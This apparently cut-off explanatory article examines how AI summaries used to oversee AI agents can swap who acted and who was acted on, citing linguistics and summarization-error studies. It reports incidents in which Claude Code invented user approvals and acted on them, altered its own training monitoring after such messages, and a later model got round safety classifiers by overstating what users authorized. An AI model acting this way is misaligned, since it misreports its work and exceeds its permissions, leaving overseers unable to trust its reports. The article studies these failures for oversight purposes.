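# Who-did-what-to-whom inversions in AI summaries used for oversight

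## Agents, patients and the ways a summary can confuse them

Role inversion is an error in which a summary swaps the participant that did something with the one it was done to. For example, the source reads "Program A shut down program B," and the summary reads "Program B shut down program A." The names and the verb are still correct, so someone who has only the summary cannot see the error.

The error matters because language models, AI systems that read and write text, now summarize records for the people who supervise other AI systems. An AI agent (a language model that takes actions with tools, alone or with other models) can produce far more logs than anyone will read. Safety teams use summaries to decide whether to restrict an agent, incident investigators use them to reconstruct a failure, and auditors use them to check that whoever took an action had the authority to take it. They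 all need to know who did what to whom. Nobody seems to have measured how often summaries written for oversight get this wrong, so most of the evidence comes from related fields, such as news summarization, dialogue and linguistics, and some of it applies to oversight better than the rest.

The four-line log below is invented and serves as the example from here on. Build-agent, deploy-agent and test-agent are AI agents working on the same software. Rao is a human engineer.

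1. build-agent suspended deploy-agent
2. deploy-agent asked Rao for help
3. Rao reinstated deploy-agent
4. deploy-agent suspended test-agent

Deploy-agent appears in every line. It is acted on in lines 1 and 3 and acts in lines 2 and 4. Lines 1 and 4 share a verb and describe reversible events, meaning that either participant could plausibly have suspended the other, so only the grammar (or, in a real log, the actor and target fields) shows which one did. Line 3 is safer because readers know that engineers reinstate AI agents and that AI agents don't normally reinstate engineers, so they could correct a garbled version.

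### Roles and grammatical positions

In linguistics, the participant that performs an action has the agent role, and the participant it is done to has the patient role. In line 1, build-agent has the agent role and deploy-agent has the patient role. The subject of a plain active sentence usually has the agent role, and readers rely on this even without other clues. In *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006), Kako asked people to rate the participants in transitive sentences, including nonsense ones such as "The rom mecked the zarg". *Semantic Proto-Roles*, by Reisinger, Rudinger and colleagues, reports that people in all of Kako's experiments judged the subjects more agent-like and the objects more patient-like. So a reader who meets an inverted sentence about two unfamiliar programs will probably assume that the subject performed the action.

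In a passive sentence, the subject is no longer the agent. "Deploy-agent was suspended by build-agent" describes the same event as line 1, but deploy-agent is now the subject while still being the patient. Only the words "was" and "by" show that deploy-agent is the patient. Active sentences can also have the patient as their subject. *The Proposition Bank* (Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury, 2005) begins with "John broke the window" and "The window broke". The window is the thing that breaks in both, but it is the object of the first sentence and the subject of the second.

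PropBank, by Palmer and colleagues, adds role labels to every verb in a large collection of *Wall Street Journal* text. Because a single list of roles that suits all verbs has proved very hard to define, they number the roles separately for each verb. Arg0 is generally the participant most like a typical doer, Arg1 is the one most like a typical patient, and higher numbers cover whatever else the verb needs. With "offer", a company (Arg0) offers a stake (Arg1) to the public (Arg2). In "an amendment offered by Rep. Peter DeFazio", the amendment comes first but is still Arg1. In "Subcontractors will be offered a settlement", the subject is Arg2 and the sentence has no Arg0.

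The University of Colorado's *Predicate* entry on "suspend", the verb in lines 1 and 4, has one sense for halting a process and another, listed under the noun, for suspending someone as a punishment. In both senses, whoever suspends is Arg0 and whatever gets suspended is Arg1. For line 2, the University of Colorado's *ask v* entry labels the asker Arg0, the favour Arg1 and the hearer Arg2, so the patient is roughly the help that deploy-agent asked for, not Rao, the person it asked.

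Semantic role labelling (SRL) is the task of marking which phrase fills which role for each verb. Software can do this, and its output can be stored as a role tuple, which records an event in fixed fields. Line 1 becomes (build-agent, suspended, deploy-agent) whether the sentence is active or passive. Swapping the first and last fields produces a role inversion. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) uses a longer, seven-field tuple that includes negation, recipient, time and location.

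FrameNet, the other large resource, names roles instead of numbering them as PropBank does. *The Berkeley FrameNet Project* (Baker, Fillmore and Lowe, 1998) explains that each name belongs to a frame, a sketch of one type of situation. The driving frame has a Driver, a Vehicle and possibly a Rider or Cargo. Either the Driver or the Vehicle can be the subject, as with the Rolls Royces that "will drive down to Plymouth" in one of the paper's examples. The revenge frame, described in the project's FrameNet introduction, has an Avenger, an Offender and an Injured_Party, along with the injury and the punishment. Logs are tricky to summarize for the reason this frame illustrates. The Offender acted first and the Avenger acts now, so a summary that merges the two events can easily make the wrong one the patient.

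FrameNet's *Glossary* also has a term, "constructional null instantiation", for a role that is absent because the grammar allows or requires the omission, such as the agent of a passive verb. This omission seems to be normal with "suspend". A University of Rochester list of PropBank sentences with that verb contains about thirty in which the suspended party appears in a passive or as "a suspended" something, and none has a by-phrase naming who did the suspending. "Cuba has been suspended from OAS membership" is typical. Newspaper readers can often work out who did it from the surrounding sentences, but a summary may leave those sentences out.

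### When the doer is unclear

Suspending is an easy case. For harder ones, Dowty (1991), in *Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection*, proposed giving up sharp boundaries and treating the two roles as clusters of properties. A property counts if it follows from the meaning of the verb alone. Levin (2019), in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'*, sets out the two lists:

| Agent-like properties | Patient-like properties |
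| --- | --- |
| takes part by its own will | undergoes a change of state |
| is sentient or perceives | is an "incremental theme" (its extent measures the progress of the event, as a house does when someone builds it) |
| causes an event or a change in another participant | is causally affected by another participant |
| moves relative to another participant | is stationary relative to another participant |
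| exists independently of the event (Dowty was unsure of this one) | does not exist independently of the event (likewise) |

The participant with the most agent-like properties becomes the subject of the verb, and the one with the most patient-like properties becomes the object. The subject of "assassinate" has every agent-like property in the left column. The subject of "see" perceives but need not intend or cause anything, so linguists often call it an experiencer rather than an agent.

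In the log, build-agent is the agent because it changed deploy-agent's state, and deploy-agent is the patient because it underwent the change. Causation is enough to assign these roles, so we don't have to decide whether software has a will or sentience. Dowty thought sentience a matter of degree and pointed to computers and intelligent animals. Levin notes that three of the agent-like properties necessarily come with a patient-like partner; for example, causing a change requires something that undergoes it. A summary that inverts the roles therefore switches both the cause and the thing affected, and describes a coherent event that never happened.

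"Smith and Jones debated" and "Smith debated Jones" are true in the same circumstances, but in Levin's other examples the two forms differ in meaning. "Kim and Sandy collided" implies that both were moving, whereas "Kim collided with Sandy" allows that Sandy was standing still. A summary saying that two AI agents "collided" over a file therefore doesn't show which one ran into the other's work.

Delegation is a second awkward case, and AI agents delegate a lot. Palmer and colleagues encountered it in the sentence "Mr. Dinkins would march his staff out of board meetings". The staff march, but Dinkins makes them do it. PropBank labels such a causer ArgA, though only for a small set of verbs, mostly of motion. If Rao had ordered deploy-agent to suspend test-agent, deploy-agent would still have the agent role because it performed the action. A reviewer would want the summary to include Rao's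 order as a separate event, since "Rao suspended test-agent" hides the fact that an AI agent carried out the suspension.

Reisinger and colleagues turned Dowty's properties into plain questions, such as whether a participant "chose to be involved", and had people answer on a five-point scale from very unlikely to very likely. One trusted annotator then worked through roughly 5,000 uses of verbs in PropBank. The results supported Dowty's account of subjects and objects, but they contained far more combinations of properties than any existing list of roles allows for. "Agent role" and "patient role" are therefore simplifications that work well for verbs like "suspend", "delete" or "block", but less well for "negotiate".

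### The errors, one at a time

A summary is faithful if the source supports every statement in it. Here is a faithful summary of the log: "Build-agent suspended deploy-agent. Deploy-agent asked Rao, an engineer, for help. Rao reinstated deploy-agent, which then suspended test-agent." A reviewer who read this would probably first ask why build-agent suspended deploy-agent, and then whether Rao should have reinstated deploy-agent.

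If the first sentence were changed to "Deploy-agent suspended build-agent," it would be a role inversion, a summary statement that swaps the agent and patient of a source event. The reviewer would examine deploy-agent's permissions, and might well revoke them, while treating build-agent as the injured party. Line 4 makes this mistake more likely because deploy-agent did suspend test-agent, so the false and true statements together suggest a pattern of suspending other AI agents. The only remaining clue to the error is that Rao reinstated an AI agent that, according to the summary, nobody had suspended. If the summary also omitted line 3, that clue would be gone.

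"Rao suspended deploy-agent" is a one-sided role error, meaning that one participant is right and the other has been replaced by a different party from the source. The reviewer would question an engineer about something build-agent did, and build-agent would escape attention. The same statement can be either a one-sided error or an inversion, depending on which event it reports. "Test-agent suspended deploy-agent" is a one-sided role error as a report of line 1, where only the doer is wrong, but a full inversion as a report of line 4. Anyone counting these errors therefore has to decide first which event a statement is about, unless they use a broader category that covers both, like the "entity error" in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021).

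Agent omission means leaving out who acted, as in "Deploy-agent was suspended." The log supports this statement, so a summary containing it can be entirely faithful and still not tell a reviewer whom to ask. The reviewer must then go back to the log or guess. They could easily guess Rao, whose name is in the next sentence, or an automatic safety control working as intended, in which case they may see nothing to look into.

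Speaker misattribution credits one participant's words to another, as in "Rao asked deploy-agent for help." It resembles an inversion, but the error is about who spoke, and Rao was the hearer in line 2, not the patient. The consequences also differ. The reviewer would think an engineer had asked a suspended AI agent for help and then reinstated it, which looks like a breach of procedure by Rao. In fact, the AI agent lobbied for its own reinstatement, which a safety team would very much want to know.

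### What summarizing does to roles

A program could copy the four lines without making any of these mistakes. Summarizing is riskier because it rewrites sentences, and some common rewrites remove the words that showed who did what to whom.

The most obvious way is a change of voice. A summary of this log will tend to be about deploy-agent, since it is in every line, and a writer who keeps it as the subject throughout has to put lines 1 and 3 in the passive: "Deploy-agent was suspended by build-agent, asked Rao for help, was reinstated and suspended test-agent." This sentence is accurate, but small cuts can reverse who did what. Without "was" and "by", the first clause becomes the role inversion, word for word. The last "suspended" is clearly active only because "test-agent" follows it. If the writer cuts "test-agent" to save space, the sentence ends "was reinstated and suspended", which wrongly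 implies that deploy-agent was suspended a second time, when it actually suspended another agent.

Turning the verb into a noun has a similar effect. The University of Colorado entry on "suspend" includes "their suspension of their nuclear activities", where the first "their" marks who did the suspending, and "the truce suspension", where "truce" is the thing suspended. "Deploy-agent's suspension" could mean that deploy-agent suspended something or that it was suspended. Most readers would assume the second, but this log records an event of each kind.

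Summaries merge events, and lines 1 and 4 are easy to merge because they share a verb and a participant. "Deploy-agent was involved in two suspensions" is true but doesn't show who suspended whom. Whoever expands that sentence later, perhaps a second model summarizing the first one's summary, has to look up the roles or guess them. Another merged version, "build-agent and deploy-agent suspended test-agent", keeps both doers but drops deploy-agent as a patient, so build-agent wrongly shares the blame for the suspension in line 4.

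Summaries replace names with pronouns to make the prose easier to read. But in "Build-agent suspended deploy-agent. It then asked Rao for help," "it" could grammatically refer to either program. "He" and "she" often make this clear in a story about people, whereas AI agents are all "it". Role labels don't help much here because Palmer and colleagues left coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) out of PropBank. A labeller can correctly mark "it" as the asker without identifying which program "it" refers to.

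Transcripts add another problem because the participants speak in the first person, while a summary is usually in the third. Suppose deploy-agent's actual message to Rao was "I was suspended and I need you to reinstate me." A summarizer has to replace "I", "you" and "me" with names, and all three depend on who was speaking. If it attributes the message to Rao, this speaker misattribution causes two role errors, and the summary describes Rao as having been suspended and having asked deploy-agent for reinstatement. The turn labels may not identify the speaker, because many systems mark each turn only as "user" or "assistant", and when AI agents write to one another, the "user" can be another AI agent.

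## Two views of how far oversight summaries can be trusted

People who rely on AI summaries for oversight can take two views of these errors, which we can call the triage view and the attribution view. On the triage view, summaries are accurate enough to show reviewers where to look, as long as the reviewers read the original record before they act. On the attribution view, confusing who did or said something is a separate kind of failure that an overall accuracy score can hide, so a good score isn't very reassuring. Nobody seems to have argued either view in full with role inversions in mind. The triage view comes mostly from an Anthropic team that looks for customers misusing the company's Claude models. The attribution view comes mostly from programmers whose coding tool credited them with instructions they never gave.

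### Summaries as a guide to what to read

In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, which lets Claude operate a computer by clicking and typing. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published the following February by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, explains how the company watches for abuse of it. This is hard because some harms only show up across many interactions. A request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each interaction separately can't tell the two apart, and it may also miss types of harm it wasn't trained to find.

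Their method has two rounds of summarizing. In the first, a language model turns each interaction into a structured summary of what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used. An interaction can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read), but its summary can be a few hundred, so hundreds of summaries fit into a single prompt. In the second round, a model summarizes these into a report, usually on one user's activity, that breaks down the types of use, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions.

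The summarizer's instructions also define several tiers of harm, with examples, and the model assigns a tier that helps the team decide what people should review. The instructions tell it to flag overt harms that the definitions don't cover, and it did so with attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. A member of Anthropic's Safeguards team then reads the report. If they agree it points to a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The user gets a warning or a ban only if the originals confirm the problem.

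All of this depends on the first-round summaries, so the team compared a sample of them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the originals. The sample covered both real use and deliberate attempts by staff to misuse the model. Raters judged whether each summary was accurate, meaning free of hallucinated content, and whether it was complete. They answered "Yes", "Mostly" (minor deficiencies), "Partially" (major deficiencies) or "No". They gave 96% of the summaries "Mostly" or better for accuracy and 98% for completeness.

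These are good results, but Sumers and colleagues don't give the sample size. If the raters read 50 summaries, 96% means two fell short, and the true share of inadequate summaries could plausibly be between about 1% and 13%. With 5,000 summaries, the range would be roughly 3.5% to 4.6%.

They also don't describe the errors the raters found. A role inversion contains no invented names or actions, so a rater looking for hallucinated content might pass it, while a rater who asked whether the summary was misleading would probably fail it. Since the question was whether the summary was accurate enough to judge harm, a rater could also reasonably call an inversion minor if the user looked equally harmful either way. Any inversions could therefore be among the 4% that failed or the 96% that passed.

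A summarizer also has fewer chances to swap people in computer use than in the log in the previous section. Most interactions presumably involve one user and one model, and the team usually groups the summaries by user before the second round. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and its successors probably make fewer mistakes of every kind.

Errors in single summaries matter less to Anthropic than they would to an incident investigator. If 4% of first-round summaries are inadequate, a report built from 200 of them will include about eight bad ones. That hardly matters for spotting a click farm, because the other 192 show the same pattern. An investigator often needs to know about one event, such as who suspended deploy-agent, and may have only one summary of it.

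### Which errors the originals can correct

The triage view's main defence is that reviewers check the originals. This works well against an inversion that makes an innocent party look guilty. A reviewer who wrongly suspects deploy-agent of suspending build-agent and opens line 1 of the log has a good chance of seeing the mistake before acting on the suspicion.

But the same inversion makes a guilty party look innocent. If the safety team keeps a separate report on each AI agent, as Anthropic does for each user, the report on build-agent would describe it as the victim of a suspension. Nothing in that report would suggest a violation, so under Anthropic's procedure nobody would open the original. The team would learn of build-agent's part only if the reviewer looking into deploy-agent followed it up.

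Sumers and colleagues found the second-round reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" in practice, but they give no figure for this. They also measured the precision of the harm labels (how many flagged cases were really harmful) and their recall (how many harmful cases the labels caught), but did not publish the numbers. The human reviewers whose judgements served as the standard began by reading the same reports, so this measure of recall could easily miss harmful cases where the report made the user look innocent.

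Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, tested the method outside Anthropic. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, includes 52 malicious computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or deleting system logs to hide evidence. AI agents attempted the tasks while a second language model, the monitor, tried to detect that the tasks were malicious. When the monitors could read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, they caught about 77% of the tasks, averaged over four monitors and nine agents.

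Tian and colleagues then had two of the monitors use Anthropic's two-round summaries on one of the AI agents. An earlier version of their abstract reported an improvement of at most 4%, but the latest version reports gains of up to 13%, with the stronger monitor gaining more. Summarizing probably helps because a single step can look harmless on its own. Copying someone's photos into an upload folder, for example, might be a backup or the start of a theft, and the monitor needs the surrounding steps to know which.

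This supports the triage view on detection but provides very little evidence about roles. Each task has one AI agent carrying out one instruction, so there is hardly anyone to confuse it with. A monitor would also get full credit for flagging the task as malicious even if it blamed the wrong party.

### Confusing the speaker as its own kind of failure

The attribution view has much less evidence behind it, mostly anecdotes, though striking ones. For months, programmer Gareth Dwyer had let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work on some low-importance servers without asking permission for each step. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), he describes two incidents from late January.

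In one incident, Dwyer asked Claude to preview a draft article and list the five worst typos. Claude listed five real typos, then wrote, as if it were Dwyer, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" In the other incident, Claude failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. It answered its own question with "That's enough, thanks!" and added, still in Dwyer's voice, that it would check the missing routes by hand.

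Claude Code's reply about the typos was a short account of a transcript, given to the person overseeing the work, although Claude Code wasn't writing a summary in either case. The reply was wrong about who had authorized the publication, which makes it a speaker misattribution in the terms of the previous section. An auditor who relied on it would conclude that Dwyer had approved the typos and ordered the article to go out.

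In *Claude mixes up who said what* (April 2026), Dwyer argues that the bug is "categorically distinct" from hallucination and from giving an AI agent too much access. The article adds two cases from other people. A Reddit user showed Claude giving the instruction "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an expensive AI chip) and then attributing it to the user. A programmer called nathell shared a transcript in which Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own answer as the user's approval.

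An accuracy score could hide this. A summary of the typo incident might read, "Claude found five typos. Dwyer said they were intentional and asked for the article to go live. Claude published it." The first and third sentences are true. The second reports a real message from the transcript and gets only the speaker wrong. A scorer who counts correct details would give this summary a high mark, although it shifts responsibility for the mistake from the AI agent to the human.

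That is a good reason to count attribution errors separately, but it is less clear whether they are a different kind of failure. Claude could plausibly have been hallucinating as usual and happened to make up a message from the user. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent page about a later Claude model, lists a bug report that fits this explanation. According to the bug report's title, the model invented a tool's output "(and even a user instruction)" after some of its parallel operations had stopped. If the same weakness causes attribution errors and other hallucinations, general progress against hallucination should reduce attribution errors too.

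Dwyer's cases also can't show how common the problem is. Dwyer saw it a few times in one day and then not again for months, and suspects that people notice only when Claude gives itself permission to do something bad. If so, harmless cases like the flight search mostly go unreported. But the cases people do post online are likely to be the most dramatic ones.

### The model or the software around it

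Dwyer at first blamed the harness, the software that passes messages between the user, the model and its tools, for wrongly labelling some of Claude's internal text as coming from the user, so that Claude then treated that text as the user's. After the April article reached the top of Hacker News, several readers doubted this explanation, and Dwyer added their doubts in an update. People had seen similar behaviour with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, and it seemed to happen more as a conversation approached the limit of how much text the model can process at once.

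The rival explanation is that the model writes the user's message. A chat reaches a language model as a single text, with markers showing where each participant's turn begins. A model that has learned from a great deal of text can continue either side of the conversation, and it uses the markers to determine whose turn it is. If it fails to track them, it may continue writing as the user.

*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, by Edward James Young, describes behaviour that looks like this. Young and another user had left Claude Code monitoring the training of AI models. Between checks, it would sometimes write a message headed as if a human had sent it, then act on that message. Some of these messages contained instructions to change how it monitored the training, and it followed them. Both users saw this with Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7.

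One commenter on Young's post described a similar case in which Claude had asked whether to save its changes. After a background task finished, Claude answered its own question with a reply that agreed and also asked for a new default setting. The commenter interrupted and objected. This time Claude accepted that the commenter hadn't written the reply, and said it had changed nothing. One commenter suspected that the turn markers had failed, and another that Anthropic had trained the model to predict users' messages as well as its own. A third worried that a model could imagine a user excusing it from a test and then cheat on the test without disobeying anyone.

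The two explanations have different consequences for someone summarizing the transcripts later. If the software mislabels messages, the transcript itself may be wrong. A summary could then match the transcript and still blame the wrong party, and a checker comparing the two would find no error. The reviewer would need separate evidence, such as a record of what the user typed. If the model writes lines in the user's voice and the software labels them correctly, the transcript correctly shows who wrote them, but the summarizer has to trust the label over wording that sounds just like a user.

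### Anthropic's response

Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to Dwyer directly. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, its April 2026 review of complaints about Claude Code, traced them to three product changes but didn't connect any of the changes with misattributed messages. The nearest candidate for a cause is a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning and made it forgetful. That bug can't explain all the reports of misattribution, because it arrived on March 26, two months after Dwyer's first cases, and Anthropic fixed it on April 10, before Opus 4.7 came out.

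Later changes to Claude Code address the problem and suggest that both explanations are partly right. In its June 2026 release notes, Anthropic reported fixing a fault that made the software treat messages from scheduled tasks and other automatic triggers as if the user had typed them. This was a labelling error in the software, of the general sort that Dwyer suspected. In auto mode, where Claude Code asks for confirmation less often, such messages can no longer approve a pending action.

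In July, Anthropic changed the notices that Claude receives when a background task finishes. They now state explicitly that no human has provided any input. According to the release notes, the change is meant to stop Claude Code from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals", which sounds much more like the model inventing a user's consent. This protection seems weaker than the June fix, which removes a message's power to approve anything, because the July notice works only if the model takes it into account.

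Clearer labels would help summarizers too. Newer versions of Claude Code began to include messages labelled "system" in the conversation, where vLLM, a program for running language models, had accepted only "user" and "assistant". Syraxius proposed a fix to vLLM in *Normalize Claude Code system messages*. With a third label, software notices no longer have to look like the user's words to the model or to whoever later summarizes the transcript.

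The models may also be improving. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 found it less likely than earlier models to "hallucinate inputs", a category that could include users' messages. But through internal monitoring, Anthropic also caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. A summary that repeated such an account would pass the overstatement on to the reviewer.

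### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how often summarizers make inversions. Suppose a summary covers 50 events. If the summarizer inverts one event in a thousand, about one summary in twenty will contain an inversion, which people who check the originals could probably tolerate. If it inverts one event in fifty, nearly two thirds of summaries will contain at least one. We can't determine from Sumers and colleagues' figures which rate is closer to the truth.

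Most of the available counts of these inversions come from summaries of news and dialogue, and they may not apply to logs. A log may have a field that names the actor, which should make the actor easier to identify than in prose. But compared with news, logs of AI agents probably contain more events in which the actor and target could plausibly be swapped.

If most errors come from missing or misleading labels, better record-keeping should remove them, and the triage view becomes easier to defend. If language models are bad at keeping track of who did what, the errors will be harder to fix, because a second model checking the summary may have the same weakness as the one that wrote it.

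The triage view also assumes that somebody notices the inversion. An automatic checker might flag the swapped sentence, or a person might spot it after opening the original, and studies of reviewers give some idea of how often people do. But under a procedure like Anthropic's, people open the original only when the summary has already made them suspicious.

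## How often summaries invert roles

The closest thing to a count of role inversions in oversight summaries comes from a late-2024 language model's summaries of chats between a person and an AI assistant. At most 24% of those summaries, and at most about one sentence in eighteen, credited something to the wrong speaker. The true shares could be much lower, newer models probably do better, and logs may be easier or harder to summarize than chats. Other studies don't narrow the range much, mainly because they count inversions together with other errors.

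### Inversions inside "entity error"

FRANK, the 2021 dataset with the broad "entity error" category, is a good example of how inversions go uncounted. Pagnoni and colleagues gathered 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles, and three crowd workers read each of the 4,942 sentences in them. The workers decided whether the article supported the sentence and, if not, chose the type of error from a list. They found at least one error in 60% of the summaries.

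The 60% figure describes models that are now more than five years old, and it depends heavily on how much those models rewrote. One of them, the pointer-generator network, can copy words straight from an article. On stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, it often copied whole sentences, and 26% of its summaries had an error. On XSum, a collection that calls for a single, more freely worded sentence, more than 96% of its summaries had one.

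An entity error is a statement with the right verb but the wrong main participants, or with wrong details about them. The definition explicitly includes swapped participants, which Pagnoni and colleagues compare to an "agent-patient swap". In their example, though, only one participant is wrong: a sentence says that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019, when the article said it had approved an Ebola vaccine. A summarizer is unlikely to invert this event, because the sentence would then say that the vaccine approved the FDA. Many news events are similarly implausible in reverse, so entity errors could be very common in news while inversions are rare. Entity errors were among the two most frequent types on both sets of articles, but this doesn't show whether inversions were common or rare.

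Going back to split the category would be hard because the workers often disagreed about error types. They scored 0.58 for agreement on whether a sentence was faulty, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only 0.39 on what was wrong with it, even though this figure covers only the sentences that all three had called faulty.

Some role errors would also have ended up in other categories. Suppose a summary of the log from the first section reads, "Build-agent suspended deploy-agent. It then suspended test-agent." Most readers will wrongly take "it" to mean build-agent, but a FRANK worker would probably have called this a coreference error (a pronoun that points to the wrong thing). People who compare a summary with its source can also overlook a swap, so even a broad category may not include every swap.

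The better models of the time were trained on large amounts of general text before learning to summarize, and they made fewer errors about verbs and participants on the CNN and *Daily Mail* stories. Errors that span several sentences, including wrong pronouns, remained a problem and made up a larger share of these models' errors. If that trend has continued, a modern summarizer is less likely to write "Deploy-agent suspended build-agent" than to use a misleading "it".

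### Who said what in a conversation

Conversations are more like the transcripts of AI agents than news is, because the participants speak in the first person. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) separates subject-object errors from wrong pronouns. That category is the closest the older work comes to a count of inversions, but the summaries came from versions of BART, a small model that researchers had trained specifically to summarize. *Reference Matters* (Gao and colleagues, 2023), a dataset that also covers dialogue, uses categories like FRANK's, so swaps are again grouped with other entity errors.

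Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, had two general-purpose language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and the much smaller Alpaca-13B, summarize the conversations from both datasets. Two professional fact-checkers with training in linguistics marked every passage that the conversation contradicted or didn't support. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries had at least one such passage. An earlier study had found errors in fewer than 5% of news summaries by GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor. The stronger model therefore did several times worse on conversations than the weaker one did on news. The studies may also have differed in strictness, but the gap is too large to assume that a rate from either setting will hold for logs.

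Many of the errors counted against GPT-4 were reasonable guesses. In one chat, a couple discuss who will pick up Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4 calls Johnny "their son", which neither of them says. Such guesses made up about 38% of the errors by the two language models and 1% of BART's. Faulty logic, such as events in the wrong order, made up 17% of the language models' errors and more than half of BART's.

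Errors about people, which Ferracane and colleagues call "referential errors", made up about the same share of old and new models' errors, but the kind of error changed. Of BART's referential errors, 95% were coreference errors and only 5% were misattributions, which credit information or a statement to the wrong source. For the newer language models, misattributions made up 58%. These models had apparently become good enough with pronouns that most of their remaining referential errors were about who said what.

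In one of their examples, this produces a role inversion. A participant labelled Person2 says, "Please call me or send e-mail." The summary has Person1 saying that Person2 could call or email "them". The summarizer got the speaker wrong, so the person who was supposed to receive the call became the one who would make it.

These figures give a rough upper limit on how often GPT-4's summaries misattribute something. Reasonable guesses and faulty logic together account for about 55% of the language models' errors, so referential errors can't exceed 45%. Misattributions make up 58% of referential errors, and so at most about 26% of all errors. If GPT-4's errors had the same mix as those of the two models together, and each faulty summary contained one error, then at most about 6% of its summaries would misattribute something (26% of the 23% with errors). Summaries with several errors would raise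 this limit. If Alpaca made more than its share of the misattributions, GPT-4's figure would be lower.

### Summaries of chats with an AI assistant

The best recent evidence comes from *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), in which Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues at the University of Southern California and the bank Capital One set out to create a list of errors designed for conversations. They argue that lists adapted from news ignore what happens when "I" and "you" become "the human" and "the assistant", and that the categories in earlier lists overlap. In one earlier scheme, almost any error could also count as a "contradiction".

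The researchers started with 200 conversations between people and an AI assistant, on everyday topics such as recipes and television shows, from a collection Anthropic released in 2022. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarized each conversation in a paragraph of two to nine sentences. Two full-time annotators then checked every summary for each of ten errors, and the researchers settled any disagreements. After they dropped eight poor examples, 192 summaries with 835 sentences remained. Nobody had prompted the model to make mistakes, so any errors occurred naturally.

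Speaker misattribution is one of the ten. In Ramnath and colleagues' example, a person says that a recipe sounds "very yummy", and the summary attributes this opinion to the assistant. They found that 24% of summaries had at least one dialogue-level error. This figure must exclude summaries that only skipped a turn, because those alone made up 29.7%. The other dialogue-level errors are speaker misattribution, turns in the wrong order, and assumptions about a speaker's gender, race or other identity. The last of these never occurred. So the misattribution rate is at most 24%, and it is lower if some summaries had only the turns in the wrong order.

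Summaries that contained a misattribution had an average of one sentence with the error. Even if all 46 summaries behind the 24% had contained one, only about 46 of the 835 sentences, or 5.5%, would have been misattributed.

Most of the misattributions fell in the middle of the summary, though Ramnath and colleagues defined the middle broadly, as three sentences out of five or five out of nine. Still, their summaries typically open with what the person asked for, which leaves little room to confuse the speakers. A reviewer who checks only the first and last sentences of a summary against the transcript would miss most of these errors.

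The conditions made the task fairly easy. Each conversation had two speakers, labeled "Human" and "Assistant", who took turns. Ramnath and colleagues also told Llama to write in the active voice and showed it two examples that name the speaker in almost every clause. A summarizer without those instructions could use the passive voice and leave out who acted. But Llama 3.3 70B is weak by the standards of late 2026, and a current model would very likely make fewer mistakes on the same 192 conversations.

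The speaker in a transcript may also not be the one who acted. When an AI agent's own turn contains the action, crediting the turn to another agent gives the action to the wrong party. But suppose Rao writes to an assistant, "Build-agent suspended deploy-agent," and the summary says Rao reported that deploy-agent suspended build-agent. The summary names the right speaker but inverts the roles. Ramnath and colleagues' annotators would presumably have called this "wrong linking" (joining the wrong items together) or "changed meaning". Hallucinations inside a turn were far more common than hallucinations about turns, and appeared in 62% of summaries. Most of them surely had nothing to do with roles, but the 24% ceiling doesn't cover the ones that did.

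In a related error, 20.8% of the summaries presented something a speaker had said as fact. Suppose deploy-agent falsely tells Rao that build-agent suspended it. A summary that states the suspension as fact puts build-agent in the agent role of an event that never happened. A faithful summary would be "Deploy-agent said that build-agent had suspended it."

### How well other models spotted the errors

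Ramnath and colleagues then tried four language models as checkers. Each model received the conversation, the summary, the definition of one type of error and some examples, and had to label each sentence as containing that error or not. The researchers ran each check five times and combined the answers.

They scored the checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two percentages: how many faulty summaries the checker flagged, and how many sound ones it passed. Guessing gives about 50%. These are the results for the three errors most likely to involve roles, with each summary counted as a whole:

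| Checker | Speaker misattribution | Wrong linking | Changed meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 54.1% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 53.0% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 58.7% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

Speaker misattribution was the easiest of the three for every checker, but the best score, about 73%, is too low to correct the count. If 100 out of 1,000 summaries misattribute something, a checker that is right 73% of the time on both faulty and sound summaries will flag 73 faulty ones and 243 sound ones, so more than three quarters of its alarms will be false. That share would be higher if misattributions were rarer.

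The results for wrong linking are worse. A swap inside a reported event would probably be classed as wrong linking, and only GPT-5 did much better than guessing there. The checkers nearly failed on changed meaning, but this may partly reflect strict annotators, since Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models accepted more rewording than people did. They also say that better prompts might have raised the scores. All four checkers are at least a year old, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

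### Companies that trade places

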